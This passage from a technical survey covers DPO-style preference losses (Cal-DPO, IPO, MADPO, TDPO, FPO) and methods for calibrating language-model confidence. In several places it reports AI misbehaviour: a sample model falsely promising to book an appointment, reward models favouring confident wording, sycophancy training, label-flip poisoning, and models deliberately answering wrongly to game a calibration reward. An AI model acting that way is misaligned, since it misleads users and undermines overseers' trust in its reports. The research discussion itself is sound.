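$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Cal\text{-}DPO}} = -\log\sigma(a-b) + \Big(a - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2 + \Big(b + \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

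The first term is DPO's without the β. The targets come from assuming true rewards of +½ for the preferred response and −½ for the rejected one, then dividing by β. With β = 0.1, training pulls the preferred response's log-ratio towards +5 and the rejected one's towards −5, a margin of 10, which is twice IPO's.

A little algebra shows what Cal-DPO adds to IPO. The two squared terms are equal to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(m - \frac{1}{\beta}\Big)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(a+b)^2$$

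The left part is an IPO loss with a doubled target. The right part penalises any shared drift of the two log-ratios away from zero, which IPO does not penalise. In the worked pair, log-ratios of +2 and −5 give a Cal-DPO loss of 9, while −5 and −12 give a loss of 149.

The DPO term matters little compared with the squared terms. At the first step with β = 0.1, the squared terms contribute a gradient of magnitude 10 for each response, and the DPO term adds 0.5. When the margin nears 10, the DPO term contributes almost nothing. Cal-DPO is therefore close to a pure regression toward two fixed numbers. A later application to protein design, *Antigen-specific Antibody Multi-modal Foundation Model for Functional Antibody Design* (2026), gives the calibration terms a separate weight, so developers can set their strength independently of the target.

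Xiao and colleagues prove that Cal-DPO minimises an upper bound on the RLHF objective, but the proof uses the true reward of each response, which the practical loss replaces with ±½. Their definition of calibration also drops the normalising term $\log Z(x)$ that links reward to probability in DPO's derivation. As a result, a response that is already likely may be unable to reach its target. If its reference probability is 50%, training can at most double that probability, so its log-ratio cannot exceed 0.69 and cannot reach a target of +5.

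### Cal-DPO's results

Xiao and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on human preferences, once for summaries and once for dialogue, with GPT-4 as the judge. For reasoning they trained a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model on UltraFeedback. The first two columns give win rates against the response that raters had preferred, and the others give benchmark accuracy, all in per cent:

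| Method | Summaries | Dialogue | GSM8K | ARC | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | – | – | 28.1 | 58.3 | 3.2 |
| DPO | 57.6 | 59.4 | 21.8 | 61.3 | 10.5 |
| IPO | 56.5 | 55.1 | 27.1 | 60.8 | 11.5 |
| SLiC | 55.7 | 57.7 | 33.7 | 55.4 | 12.5 |
| CPO | 58.9 | 63.4 | 33.1 | 57.0 | 13.3 |
| DPO-Positive | 58.8 | 57.9 | – | – | – |
| DPO with NLL term | 55.3 | 55.3 | – | – | – |
| Cal-DPO | 59.4 | 64.6 | 34.9 | 63.2 | 21.7 |

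Cal-DPO scores highest in every column. It beats DPO by 13 points on school maths, but about half of that gain comes from avoiding a loss, since DPO scored 6 points below the supervised model and Cal-DPO scored 7 points above it. Its lead over the best rival in each column is about one or two points except on IFEval, and the results have no standard errors. The IFEval scores are oddly low, at 3% to 22%. Omura and colleagues reported about 60% on that benchmark for a Mistral-based model trained on UltraFeedback with ordinary DPO. The low scores suggest that the evaluation set-up penalised something like formatting, so the 8-point lead may not reflect a general improvement in following instructions.

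The training curves give more direct evidence of how Cal-DPO works. On both UltraFeedback and the summarisation data, the preferred response's implicit reward fell below zero under DPO. Under Cal-DPO it rose and stayed positive, while the rejected response's reward fell. Adding the same two squared terms to IPO and SLiC also improved both methods on dialogue.

It is much less clear whether the finite target contributed to this. Xiao and colleagues searched values of β from 0.001 to 0.1, found that small ones usually worked better, and state in an appendix that their experiments used 0.001, which puts the targets at +500 and −500. The preferred response in the worked pair has a reference log-probability of −42, so its log-ratio could never exceed 42, even if the model became certain of it. With such distant targets, the squared terms act as a strong, nearly constant push rather than a limit.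 The curves are consistent with this reading, since the margin kept widening throughout training.

Distant targets also do little to counter displacement. Suppose the log-ratios have fallen to −1 for the preferred response and −2 for the rejected one. At β = 0.1, the squared terms push the preferred response up twice as hard as they push the rejected one down. At β = 0.001, the two pushes differ by only 0.6%, so they are nearly equal, as in DPO. If the curves come from runs at β = 0.001, it is hard to explain from the formula why the preferred response kept its probability. Repeating the runs at β = 0.1, where the targets are attainable, would show whether calibration itself helps.

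### Weak preferences and wrong labels

A fixed scale treats a pair on which raters would split 51 to 49 the same as one on which they would all agree. Rewards of +½ and −½ imply that 73% of raters prefer the labelled response in every pair. That may be tolerable as an average, but agreement varies from pair to pair in every preference dataset.

Cal-DPO also pulls mislabelled pairs towards its targets as strongly as correctly labelled ones, so the worse response's reward moves towards +5 and the better one's towards −5. Squared losses can give mislabelled pairs even more influence. If training on similar pairs has correctly given the model a margin of −50 on a mislabelled pair, the IPO gradient on that pair is 11 times its size at the start of training, because it grows in proportion to the distance from the target. DPO's gradient can at most double. This may partly explain why IPO fell behind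 DPO on the film reviews.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) replaces the single error rate of cDPO with an estimate $\varepsilon_x$ for each pair. Writing $p = \sigma(\beta m)$, it multiplies DPO's gradient weight by

$$\frac{(1-2\varepsilon_x)\,p}{(1-2\varepsilon_x)\,p + \varepsilon_x}$$

If a pair has an estimated error rate of 30% and the model gives its label only a 10% chance of being right, the weight drops from 0.90 to 0.11. The model therefore learns little from a suspicious label that contradicts what it has learned elsewhere. But the weight never reaches zero, so this method no longer keeps the margin finite.

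### Graded and adaptive margins

The natural reply to the complaint about uniform targets is to use graded ones. Cal-DPO's squared terms accept any reward, and UltraFeedback contains a GPT-4 score for every response, so ±½ is a convenience and not a necessity. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) trains the policy to reproduce an explicit reward model's scores, which in its squared form means minimising

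$$\big(\beta m - [r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)]\big)^2$$

At β = 0.1, a score gap of 0.2 sets a target margin of 2, and a gap of 3 sets a target of 30. Both targets are finite, and the pair with closer scores gets the smaller one. In image generation, *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026) derives similar graded targets for a set of candidates, positive for those with relatively high reward and negative for the rest.

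The drawback is that the target margins depend on the reward model's scores. If the reward model gives long answers one extra point, every pair with a longer preferred response gets a target margin 10 units too wide. *Robust Preference Optimization* notes that a reliable reward model is as hard to get from noisy preferences as a reliable policy. It proposes training against a family of plausible reward models and maximising the worst-case improvement, which helps only where those models disagree.

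Other methods keep the DPO loss and adapt its strength. β-DPO raises β for a whole batch when the batch's average margin is large, and lowers it when the margin is small. Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, objects that one batch mixes easy and hard pairs, and that the linear rule can even make β negative. Rho's alternative, MADPO, trains a reward model first and takes its estimated gap $h$ for each pair. It then multiplies that pair's DPO loss by

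$$w = \frac{\sigma(c\,h)}{\sigma(h)}$$

where the coefficient $c$ is above 1 when $h$ is small and below 1 when it is large. If both orders of a pair occur in the data as often as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, the best implicit reward gap becomes $c\,h$ instead of $h$.

This method calibrates less than it seems to. For a pair with one label, $w$ is a positive constant, so the optimal margin is still infinite. For close pairs, the method deliberately creates preference over-confidence. With $c = 4$, for example, it turns a 73% preference into a 98% one. A safety rule also sets $w$ to 1 when the label strongly contradicts the reward model. This stops the weights from exploding but undoes most of the damping on easy pairs. With $h = 8$ and $c = 0.1$, the intended gap is 0.8, but the rule moves the optimum to about 7.6.

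Rho trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts and reports net win rates (wins minus losses) from a judge model. MADPO led IPO by 65 to 68 points, DPO by 31 to 35 and β-DPO by 2 to 11, depending on the sampling temperature. In the ablation, most of the gain over DPO came from amplifying the hard pairs, where the comparison is close, and little came from damping the easy pairs to limit the margin. DPO had a net win rate of 42% to 45% against the original model. Damping alone raised this to between 48% and 52%, while amplifying alone raised it to between 80% and 83%.

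*AlphaDPO* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces SimPO's fixed margin $\gamma$ with an adaptive one, $\gamma + \alpha M^*$, where $M^*$ measures how far the model has already widened a pair's margin compared with the average pair. The resulting models beat DPO and SimPO on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, with a best length-corrected win rate of 58.7% on AlpacaEval 2. But the rule requires an even wider margin on pairs that the model already separates strongly, so if one of them is mislabelled, it reinforces the mistake.

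### Reward hacking and attainable reward

None of the experiments on IPO, cDPO, Cal-DPO or MADPO described here measured reward hacking. Cal-DPO's closest test was a film-review task, where it had the highest sentiment reward (0.645, against 0.617 for DPO) and the most predictable text. This is mildly reassuring, because a model that had hacked the sentiment classifier with strings of praise would probably have written less natural text. But Xiao and colleagues had no second measure of sentiment to check the classifier against.

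This matters in one of the paper's sample dialogues, where a user asked for a vet's appointment and the Cal-DPO model promised to set it up and email the details, which a language model without tools cannot do. GPT-4 judged this more helpful than DPO's vaguer reply because it confirmed the action. If preference data contain the same bias towards false promises, calibration limits how strongly the model favours them on each pair, but it limits the preference for honest replies equally.

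Studies with corrupted labels differ in which labels they flip. Chowdhury and colleagues flipped labels at random, which leaves no consistent flaw to exploit. Rho inverted 30% of the labels, all on pairs with a large estimated gap, but reports only that the gradients stayed stable. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) considers an adversary who chooses which labels to flip. Trimming suspect pairs from the loss worked well when the attack targeted the most influential pairs, and an added regulariser helped control the deviation in another targeted attack. The paper's guarantees cover only log-linear policies, which are much simpler than a full language model.

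A finite margin also limits how much reward the model can gain when the labels are right. Suppose 1% of the reference policy's responses to a prompt are good, with a reward of 1, the rest are poor, with a reward of 0, and every comparison between a good and a poor response is labelled correctly. At β = 0.1, IPO multiplies the odds of a good response by $e^5$, or about 148, which raises the share from 1% to 60%. Cal-DPO's wider margin raises it to about 99%, and DPO's unlimited margin raises it towards 100%. At β = 1, IPO would raise it to only 1.6%.

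A developer can recover most of the lost reward by lowering β. Halving it to 0.05 doubles IPO's target margin and raises the share of good responses to 99.6%, but the larger target also applies to every mislabelled pair.

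## Calibrating the model's confidence in its answers

In the usual statistical sense, a model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, a calibrated model is right on 80% of the questions it answers with 80% confidence. Cal-DPO does not aim for this, despite its name. Researchers measure a model's confidence either from its token probabilities or by asking it to state a number, and preference tuning can distort both.

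### Expected calibration error

On a multiple-choice question, a model's confidence in option A is usually the probability of the letter A divided by the total probability of all the option letters. To compute ECE, researchers sort answers into groups by confidence, often ten of them, and average the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\big|$$

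Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in group $m$ and $N$ is the total. Take 20 invented answers:

| Answers | Correct | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 55% | 50% | 5 points |
| 6 | 3 | 85% | 50% | 35 points |
| 10 | 7 | 96% | 70% | 26 points |

The ECE is 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 35 + 0.5 × 26 = 24.5%.

A model's confidence can have a low ECE without being useful. This model gets 12 of the 20 questions right, so it would have an ECE of zero if it reported 60% confidence every time, but nobody could tell which answers to check. Many papers therefore also report the AUC, the chance that a correct answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 means that confidence is no better than chance at separating correct answers from wrong ones.

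### Why preference tuning harms calibration

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions on about 22,000 factual questions. For Mistral-7B, expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 9.7% to 37.8%. Among answers with an average token probability of at least 95%, about 4% were wrong before tuning and 25% afterwards. The chat format explains part of the change, but the tuned models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models when both were given the same bare prompts.

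Those comparisons cover all of post-training, including supervised fine-tuning. *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2023) examines the stages separately. When Mistral-7B was trained into the chat model Zephyr, its confidence on MMLU stayed about the same during supervised fine-tuning and jumped during DPO. In a Llama model trained with PPO, confidence rose at every stage.

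In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) attribute aligned models' poor calibration to over-confidence in preferences, which they call preference collapse. Like Slocum and colleagues, they argue that this over-confidence carries over to multiple-choice answers. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) also argues that the training objective is a cause, because DPO fits the probability that one response beats another and does nothing to keep an output's probability in line with how often it is right.

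He and colleagues had earlier suggested a more specific cause. A model answering a multiple-choice question has to choose both an answer and a format, such as "(A)" or "It's (A)". For a response $y$ in format $F$, its probability splits into two factors:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi(y \mid x, F)\;\pi(F \mid x)$$

Preference tuning is meant to teach good formats, but it also changes the model's confidence in its choice of answer, which was well calibrated after pretraining. To test this, He and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-7B on the simple task of picking a named word from four options, then measured calibration on MMLU. Calibration hardly changed when the two responses in each training pair gave the same letter in different formats. When they gave different letters in the same format, the model became severely over-confident, even though the training task had almost nothing to do with MMLU.

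This is consistent with the DPO loss, which keeps widening the margin between the two letters when a pair's labels never conflict. Turning this into a remedy is harder, because ordinary preference pairs differ in both content and format, and He and colleagues say it is unclear how to separate the two in open-ended answers.

If unlimited margins cause the harm, limiting them should help. Huang and colleagues capped the margin in DPO at a level that depends on the entropy of the model's predictions. Over several passes through the data with Mistral-7B, this cap removed up to 850 (35.3%) of the confident errors that standard DPO produced, without hurting general reasoning. About 1,560 still remained, while the base model made 97 in the main comparison.

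### Calibration-aware fine-tuning

Xiao and colleagues correct the model's calibration after preference tuning by fine-tuning it on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with known answers. They leave the DPO loss unchanged because developers often have the finished model but not the earlier checkpoints.

Their theory starts from the highest accuracy a model can reach with an ECE of zero. Below that threshold, in the "calibratable regime", a model can become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy. Above it, in the "non-calibratable regime", some calibration error is unavoidable by definition. Nobody knows how to calculate the threshold for a real network. A model that is right 83% of the time would have an ECE of zero if it reported 83% confidence on every question, so any trade-off between accuracy and calibration must come from how fine-tuning changes the answers and the confidence together,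 rather than from accuracy alone.

For the calibratable regime they propose calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT), which minimises $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$ for the correct letter $y$. Regularised CFT (RCFT) also trains the model to predict the text of the question, which raises accuracy, and adds an ECE penalty with weight $\lambda$. ECE depends on group accuracies that change as the model learns, so RCFT alternates between estimating them and training:

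1. Sort the training questions into groups by the model's highest confidence, and compute the accuracy $q_m$ of each group.
2. Give each question a target distribution. The model's favourite option gets probability $q_m$, and the other options share the rest in their existing order.
3. Train on the supervised loss plus $\lambda$ times the squared difference between the model's confidences and the target, then sort the questions again.

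In the invented table, the most confident group has an average confidence of 96% but an accuracy of 70%, so the penalty lowers the probability of the most probable option towards 70%. It does this even when that option is correct and the supervised loss is pushing its probability towards 100%. The alternation has been proved to converge only when there are two options, the penalty is cross-entropy and the probabilities are controlled directly.

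Xiao and colleagues tested four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on held-out questions from the same datasets. Vicuna had gone through RLHF and the others through DPO. All figures are in per cent:

| Model | ECE before | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, CFT | Accuracy before | Accuracy, CFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu | 19.53 | 11.26 | 2.39 | 62.3 | 64.1 |
| Vicuna | 14.22 | 5.98 | 3.79 | 43.4 | 44.8 |
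| Olmo 2 | 15.55 | 6.65 | 5.44 | 62.1 | 66.1 |
| Mistral | 20.10 | 8.02 | 6.51 | 63.3 | 65.1 |

The paper's main result, a fall in ECE from 14.22–20.10% to 2.39–6.51%, comes from CFT without the ECE penalty. Adding the penalty made little difference in this regime.

### The cost in accuracy and helpfulness

The penalty matters only in RCFT, and there the paper's own ablation is unflattering. The table compares RCFT without the penalty and at the recommended $\lambda = 1$, again in per cent:

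| Model | ECE, $\lambda = 0$ | ECE, $\lambda = 1$ | Accuracy, $\lambda = 0$ | Accuracy, $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu | 8.8 | 9.0 | 89.6 | 83.4 |
| Vicuna | 12.2 | 4.7 | 83.2 | 60.2 |
| Olmo 2 | 10.0 | 9.9 | 88.5 | 85.1 |
| Mistral | 9.8 | 9.8 | 90.9 | 83.0 |

On three of the four models, the penalty lowered accuracy by 3 to 8 points and left ECE unchanged. On Vicuna, it improved calibration but lowered accuracy by 23 points. Raising $\lambda$ to 1.8 cut accuracy to between 39% and 49%. Models trained on the penalty alone were only guessing, and their ECE was near zero.

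The accuracies look odd. Training on 3,000 questions without the penalty raised Llama's accuracy from 62% to about 90%. With the penalty, its score on ARC-Challenge, a dataset outside the training mix, rose only from 78% to 80%. Some test questions may have closely resembled the training ones.

Neither CFT nor RCFT reduced helpfulness much. GPT-4 preferred the CFT model's answers to the original model's in 46% to 62% of comparisons, and the RCFT model's answers in 46% to 50%. Arena-Hard scores changed by at most one point.

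### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is an obvious alternative to these methods that needs no retraining. It rescales the probabilities of the options in the same way as a sampling temperature, and developers choose the temperature $T$ using held-out questions with known answers. If a model gives one option 97% and the other three 1% each, $T = 2$ lowers the 97% to 77%. The order of the options stays the same, so accuracy does not change.

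CFT beat temperature scaling on all four models above, but that lead may not be robust. When Xiao and colleagues recomputed ECE with 14 groups instead of ten, CFT had the lower ECE in five of eight comparisons. The ranking reversed for Olmo 2 on ARC-Challenge, where temperature scaling's ECE fell from 11.6% to 2.7% and CFT's rose from 2.3% to 5.7%. Regrouping alone would not normally change ECE that much, so small differences deserve little weight.

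A later paper by an overlapping team, *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), reports less favourable results for CFT. They retested it on the same four models with a somewhat different mix of questions and training settings. CFT's ECE was about 24% on every model, while temperature scaling reached 2% to 6%. CFT did raise accuracy, which temperature scaling cannot do.

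The weakness of temperature scaling is that the best $T$ differs between tasks. When Jin et al. fitted $T$ on one kind of data and tested it on another, ECE fell on two models but rose from 17.8% to 25.1% on Llama and from 5.8% to 9.5% on Vicuna. He et al. had earlier found a similar problem with Llama-2-Chat 70B when they had only five labelled examples per task. A fixed $T$ of 2.5 was a strong baseline in that setting. Choosing $T$ so that the tuned model's probabilities matched those of its pretrained version worked even better, but this requires access to the pretrained version.

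Jin and colleagues' method, CALM, fine-tunes the model while adjusting a separate temperature and offset for each token, chosen to increase entropy on held-out questions. When the domain changed, CALM had the lowest ECE on three of the four models. On Mistral, it cut ECE from 33.5% to 8.2%, but accuracy fell from 59.8% to 51.6%. A fixed entropy penalty did worse on both, with an ECE of 21.0% and an accuracy of 44.2%. SPL, the entropy method that works inside the DPO loss, also lowered ECE, but neither paper compared it with CALM.

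A developer with a few hundred labelled questions from the right domain should probably try temperature scaling first, but it cannot restore information that tuning has destroyed. Huang and colleagues sampled repeated answers to each question and used the disagreement among them to detect errors. This gave an AUC of 0.78 on base models but 0.51 on tuned models, barely better than chance, because the tuned models tended to repeat the same wrong answer.

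### Confidence that the model states

Providers of closed models often hide token probabilities, and these are hard to interpret for long answers, so users may instead ask the model how confident it is. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, traced overconfident replies to the reward model. They appended a confidence score of 7 to 10 to one copy of a response and a score of 0 to 3 to another. Reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, even when raters had rejected the response. A model trained with DPO showed the same bias in its implicit reward.

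They changed PPO in two ways. PPO-M retrains the reward model to prefer high scores on preferred responses and low scores on rejected ones. PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output:

$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the reward for the response with its confidence score removed, $\bar r$ is a running average of past rewards and $s$ is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. A confidence of 0.9 adds 0.8 to the reward if the response is one point better than average and subtracts 0.8 if it is one point worse. For Llama-3-8B on CommonsenseQA, ECE was 17.3% with PPO, 12.1% with PPO-M and 4.6% with PPO-C, at similar accuracy.

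CDPO, their version for DPO, adds the PPO-M comparisons to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CDPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)\big) - w\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x',y_w^{+})-\hat r(x',y_w^{-})\big)+\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x',y_l^{-})-\hat r(x',y_l^{+})\big)\Big]$$

In this formula, $\hat r$ is the implicit reward, $x'$ is the prompt with a request for a confidence score, and the plus and minus signs mark copies of an answer with high and low scores. The two copies share every token up to the score, so those tokens cancel. The added terms therefore compare only the probabilities of the two scores and don't directly train the model to change its answer.

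The targets are crude, though. They are high for every preferred response and low for every rejected one, so training never rewards an intermediate score such as 5. CDPO also trains the model to be confident in the preferred response even when both responses are wrong.

Leng and colleagues started from a Mistral-7B model that had already been through DPO. As a control, they gave the same model more ordinary DPO on the same new data. The table gives results in per cent when the model reasons before answering:

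| Dataset | ECE, original DPO | ECE, more DPO | ECE, CDPO | Accuracy, more DPO | Accuracy, CDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 41.8 | 34.6 | 18.9 | 59.9 | 61.6 |
| SciQ | 9.4 | 2.1 | 5.5 | 89.8 | 88.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 18.5 | 9.2 | 6.8 | 77.6 | 76.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 32.5 | 21.7 | 17.6 | 63.8 | 61.9 |
| Object counting | 45.8 | 40.4 | 32.2 | 53.9 | 55.3 |
| Professional knowledge | 49.5 | 36.8 | 29.2 | 49.6 | 48.2 |

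CDPO beat the control on five datasets, but roughly half of the total improvement came from ordinary DPO on the new data. DPO evidently doesn't always make stated confidence less accurate, and the choice of pairs matters a good deal. On SciQ, an easy science test, CDPO's confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than the control's (AUC 0.76 against 0.67), but they were less accurate as measured by ECE.

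CDPO's accuracy was one or two points lower than the control's on four datasets and higher by about as much on the other two. It scored 15.9 on Arena-Hard, against 14.3 for the control, so there is no sign that it made the model less helpful.

### Later methods for stated confidence

Newer DPO-based methods mostly change how the preferred confidence score is chosen. *Direct Confidence Alignment* (2025) trains the model's stated confidence to match its internal probability, without reference to accuracy. This makes the model consistent, but if tuning has already pushed the internal probability of wrong answers to 95%, their stated confidence will also be 95%. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) uses correctness. It builds pairs of long answers that differ only in the confidence attached to each claim, lowering it on false claims and raising it on true ones. This keeps CDPO's useful cancellation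 without relying on raters' preferences.

Much recent work has moved to reinforcement learning. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) rewards the model using a proper scoring rule, a formula whose average is highest when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right. *LoVeC* (2025) compared DPO with reinforcement learning on long answers and found that reinforcement learning ordered confidence scores better, while DPO needed carefully built pairs that can take a lot of resources to produce. *Think Through Uncertainty* argues against reinforcement learning because sampled answers differ so much in content that the variation obscures the signal from a calibration reward.

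According to *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the confidence scores of reasoning models without special training still cluster at a few high values, whether the answers are right or wrong.

### Calibration and reward hacking

Leng and colleagues come closer to a test of reward hacking than most work on these losses, because they identified a reward model's bias toward high confidence scores and then removed it. After retraining, the reward model gave rejected responses higher rewards when their confidence scores were low. But they tested scores appended to a response, and a model can express confidence in many other ways. The retraining also leaves the reward model's other flaws in place. If raters prefer flattering falsehoods, CDPO will train the model to state high confidence in them. CFT avoids this by using true answers,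 but only for multiple-choice questions.

*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B with a deliberately bad reward, given for agreeing with planted wrong answers and for confident wording. After training, the model's ECE on 1,000 MMLU questions was 10.3%, against 9.7% for the base model, a difference that could easily be chance. This suggests that ECE would be poor at detecting sycophancy, but the evidence is weak because the model resisted the planted answers before training and the paper does not establish how much more sycophantic it became.

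Rewarding calibration can lead a model to answer wrongly on purpose so that its low confidence is accurate. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies this behaviour. Suppose the reward is $-(1-c)^2$ for a correct answer with confidence $c$ and $-c^2$ for a wrong one. If a model's answer has a 60% chance of being right, the best confidence to report for that answer is 60%, which earns −0.24 on average. The model can earn almost 0 by giving a deliberately wrong answer with confidence near zero.

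Adding a reward of 1 for correct answers removes the incentive, since an honest attempt then earns 0.36. But if the calibration part counts double, the incentive returns on every question where the model has less than a 50% chance of being right. Tan and colleagues found that models exploited such rewards on some questions in practical datasets, while rewards that met their conditions were resistant to this exploitation.

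## Constraints on the model's internal features

The regularisers so far act on outputs, such as the probability of a response or the confidence attached to an answer. Other methods limit how far training changes a model's activations, the numbers each layer computes for each token. The main DPO-style method of this kind, feature-level constrained preference optimisation (FPO), adapts an earlier penalty on next-token probabilities.

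### TDPO's token-by-token penalty

DPO's log-ratios involve only the tokens in the two recorded responses. At each position the model also gives a probability to every other token in its vocabulary, and the DPO loss ignores those. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, compare the full distributions at every position and add up the differences:

$$D(y) = \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

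Here $y_{<t}$ is the response before position $t$. The reference policy is the first argument of this divergence but the second in DPO's own penalty. The sum is therefore large when the trained model assigns very low probability to tokens that are likely under the reference policy, which makes it a natural penalty on lost variety.

When Zeng and colleagues trained a small model with DPO to write positive film reviews, $D$ grew much faster on the rejected responses than on the preferred ones. Their method, TDPO, puts the difference inside the sigmoid. The first version, TDPO-1, uses

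$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta m - \beta\,[D(y_l) - D(y_w)]\big)$$

This loss falls when $D(y_l)$ shrinks, but also when $D(y_w)$ grows, so it encourages drift on the preferred response. TDPO-2 removes that incentive with a stop-gradient, written sg, which treats a quantity as a fixed number when computing the gradient:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta m - \alpha\beta\,[D(y_l) - \mathrm{sg}(D(y_w))]\big)$$

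Only the rejected response's drift now receives a gradient, but the preferred response's drift still affects the step size because it remains inside the sigmoid. In the worked pair, where $\beta m = 0.7$, if $D(y_l) = 6$, $D(y_w) = 2$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the expression inside the sigmoid drops to 0.5 and the gradient weight rises from 0.33 to 0.38.

At that setting the penalty doesn't keep the margin finite. Suppose training cuts the log-probability of one rejected token by $L$, the reference policy gave that token a probability $p$, and the lost probability spreads proportionally over the other tokens. Then $\beta m$ rises by $\beta L$, while the penalty rises by at most $\alpha\beta pL$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta m$ always rises by more than the penalty. With $\alpha = 5$, a large cut raises the penalty by more than it raises $\beta m$ for any token with $p$ well above 0.2. This may be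 why Zeng and colleagues found the reward hard to optimise at high values of $\alpha$.

In a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on Anthropic's dialogue data, TDPO-2 raised accuracy from DPO's 59.4% to 67.3% and response entropy from 3.20 to 4.92. In a later comparison in *TGDPO* (2025), however, TDPO scored very close to DPO on AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench.

### How a sparse autoencoder describes an activation

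TDPO needs both models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Constrain Alignment with Sparse Autoencoders*, calculate that a 1,024-token input to Google's Gemma 2 produces about 262 million probabilities, nearly a tenth of the number of parameters in the 2-billion-parameter model. (They put the vocabulary at 265,000 tokens, but their total corresponds to 256,000.) Storing the reference policy's probabilities in advance, at two bytes each, would take about half a gigabyte for each text of that length.

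The model computes these probabilities from an activation vector of only a few thousand numbers. Penalising changes in that vector would be cheap, but its individual entries seldom have a clear meaning, because each one contributes to many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites the vector $h$ as a much longer list of features $c$, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the vector from the list:

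$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}} h + b), \qquad \hat h = W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\top} c$$

The function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Researchers train the two matrices on the activations of a frozen language model to minimise

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert c \rVert_1$$

The squared term penalises poor reconstruction, and the other term penalises the sum of the feature activations. Suppose $h = (3, 3)$. The autoencoder could build it from two features along the axes, each with an activation of 3, for a total of 6. A single feature along the diagonal needs an activation of 4.24, so the penalty is lower when one feature matches the whole pattern.

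Each feature tends to respond to one recognisable kind of text, such as French or flattery, and researchers label it by looking at the passages that activate it. The autoencoder that Yin and colleagues used for Gemma-2-2B has about 16,000 features, but fewer than 50 are significantly active at any one time.

### Building the FPO loss

FPO replaces TDPO's sum over the vocabulary with a comparison of features. For each response, it takes these steps:

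1. Encode one layer's activations at every token into features, for both the trained model and the reference policy.
2. Average each feature over the tokens of the response, giving $\bar c_\theta$ and $\bar c_{\mathrm{ref}}$.
3. Keep the set $I_k$ of features that are among the $k$ most active in either model.
4. Add up the squared differences and divide by $k$:

$$D_F(y) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in I_k} \big(\bar c_{\theta,i} - \bar c_{\mathrm{ref},i}\big)^2$$

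The preference part of the loss uses SimPO's length normalisation but keeps the reference policy. Writing $a$ and $b$ for the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses, the full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{FPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\frac{a}{|y_w|} - \frac{b}{|y_l|}\right] - \alpha\beta\,\big[D_F(y_l) - \mathrm{sg}(D_F(y_w))\big]\right)$$

Developers can compute everything that depends on the reference policy before training. They store one number per pair for the log-probabilities and $k$ feature values per response, and never load the reference policy again. It is unclear how this works for a feature that becomes strong only during training, which belongs in $I_k$ but whose reference value may not be among the $k$ stored ones.

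In the worked pair, the log-ratios are +2 over 40 tokens and −5 over 30. With $\beta = 0.1$, the preference part is 0.022. Suppose the feature drift is 4 on the rejected response and 1 on the preferred one. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the penalty is 0.15, so the expression inside the sigmoid is −0.128. Reducing the rejected response's drift from 4 to 3 would lower the loss by 0.026, so training pushes that drift down. As in TDPO-2, no gradient flows through the preferred response's drift.

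Yin and colleagues report $\beta = 0.1$ for FPO, against 2 for SimPO. A coefficient this small, once divided by response length, leaves the preference part near zero and the gradient weight near 0.5, so DPO's usual slowdown on well-separated pairs hardly occurs. The feature penalty is therefore the main limit on the margin. Because the penalty is squared, it could eventually outgrow the gain from lowering the rejected response's probability, which would keep the margin finite. But this holds only if the model can't lower that probability through changes the penalty doesn't measure.

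Averaging over tokens leaves one such gap. If a feature has an activation of 4 on the first token and 0 on the second, and training swaps the two, the average is still 2 and the penalty is zero.

Yin and colleagues prove that a small change in features implies a small KL divergence. If the autoencoder reconstructs activations accurately and the changes in the model's outputs are small, then at each token

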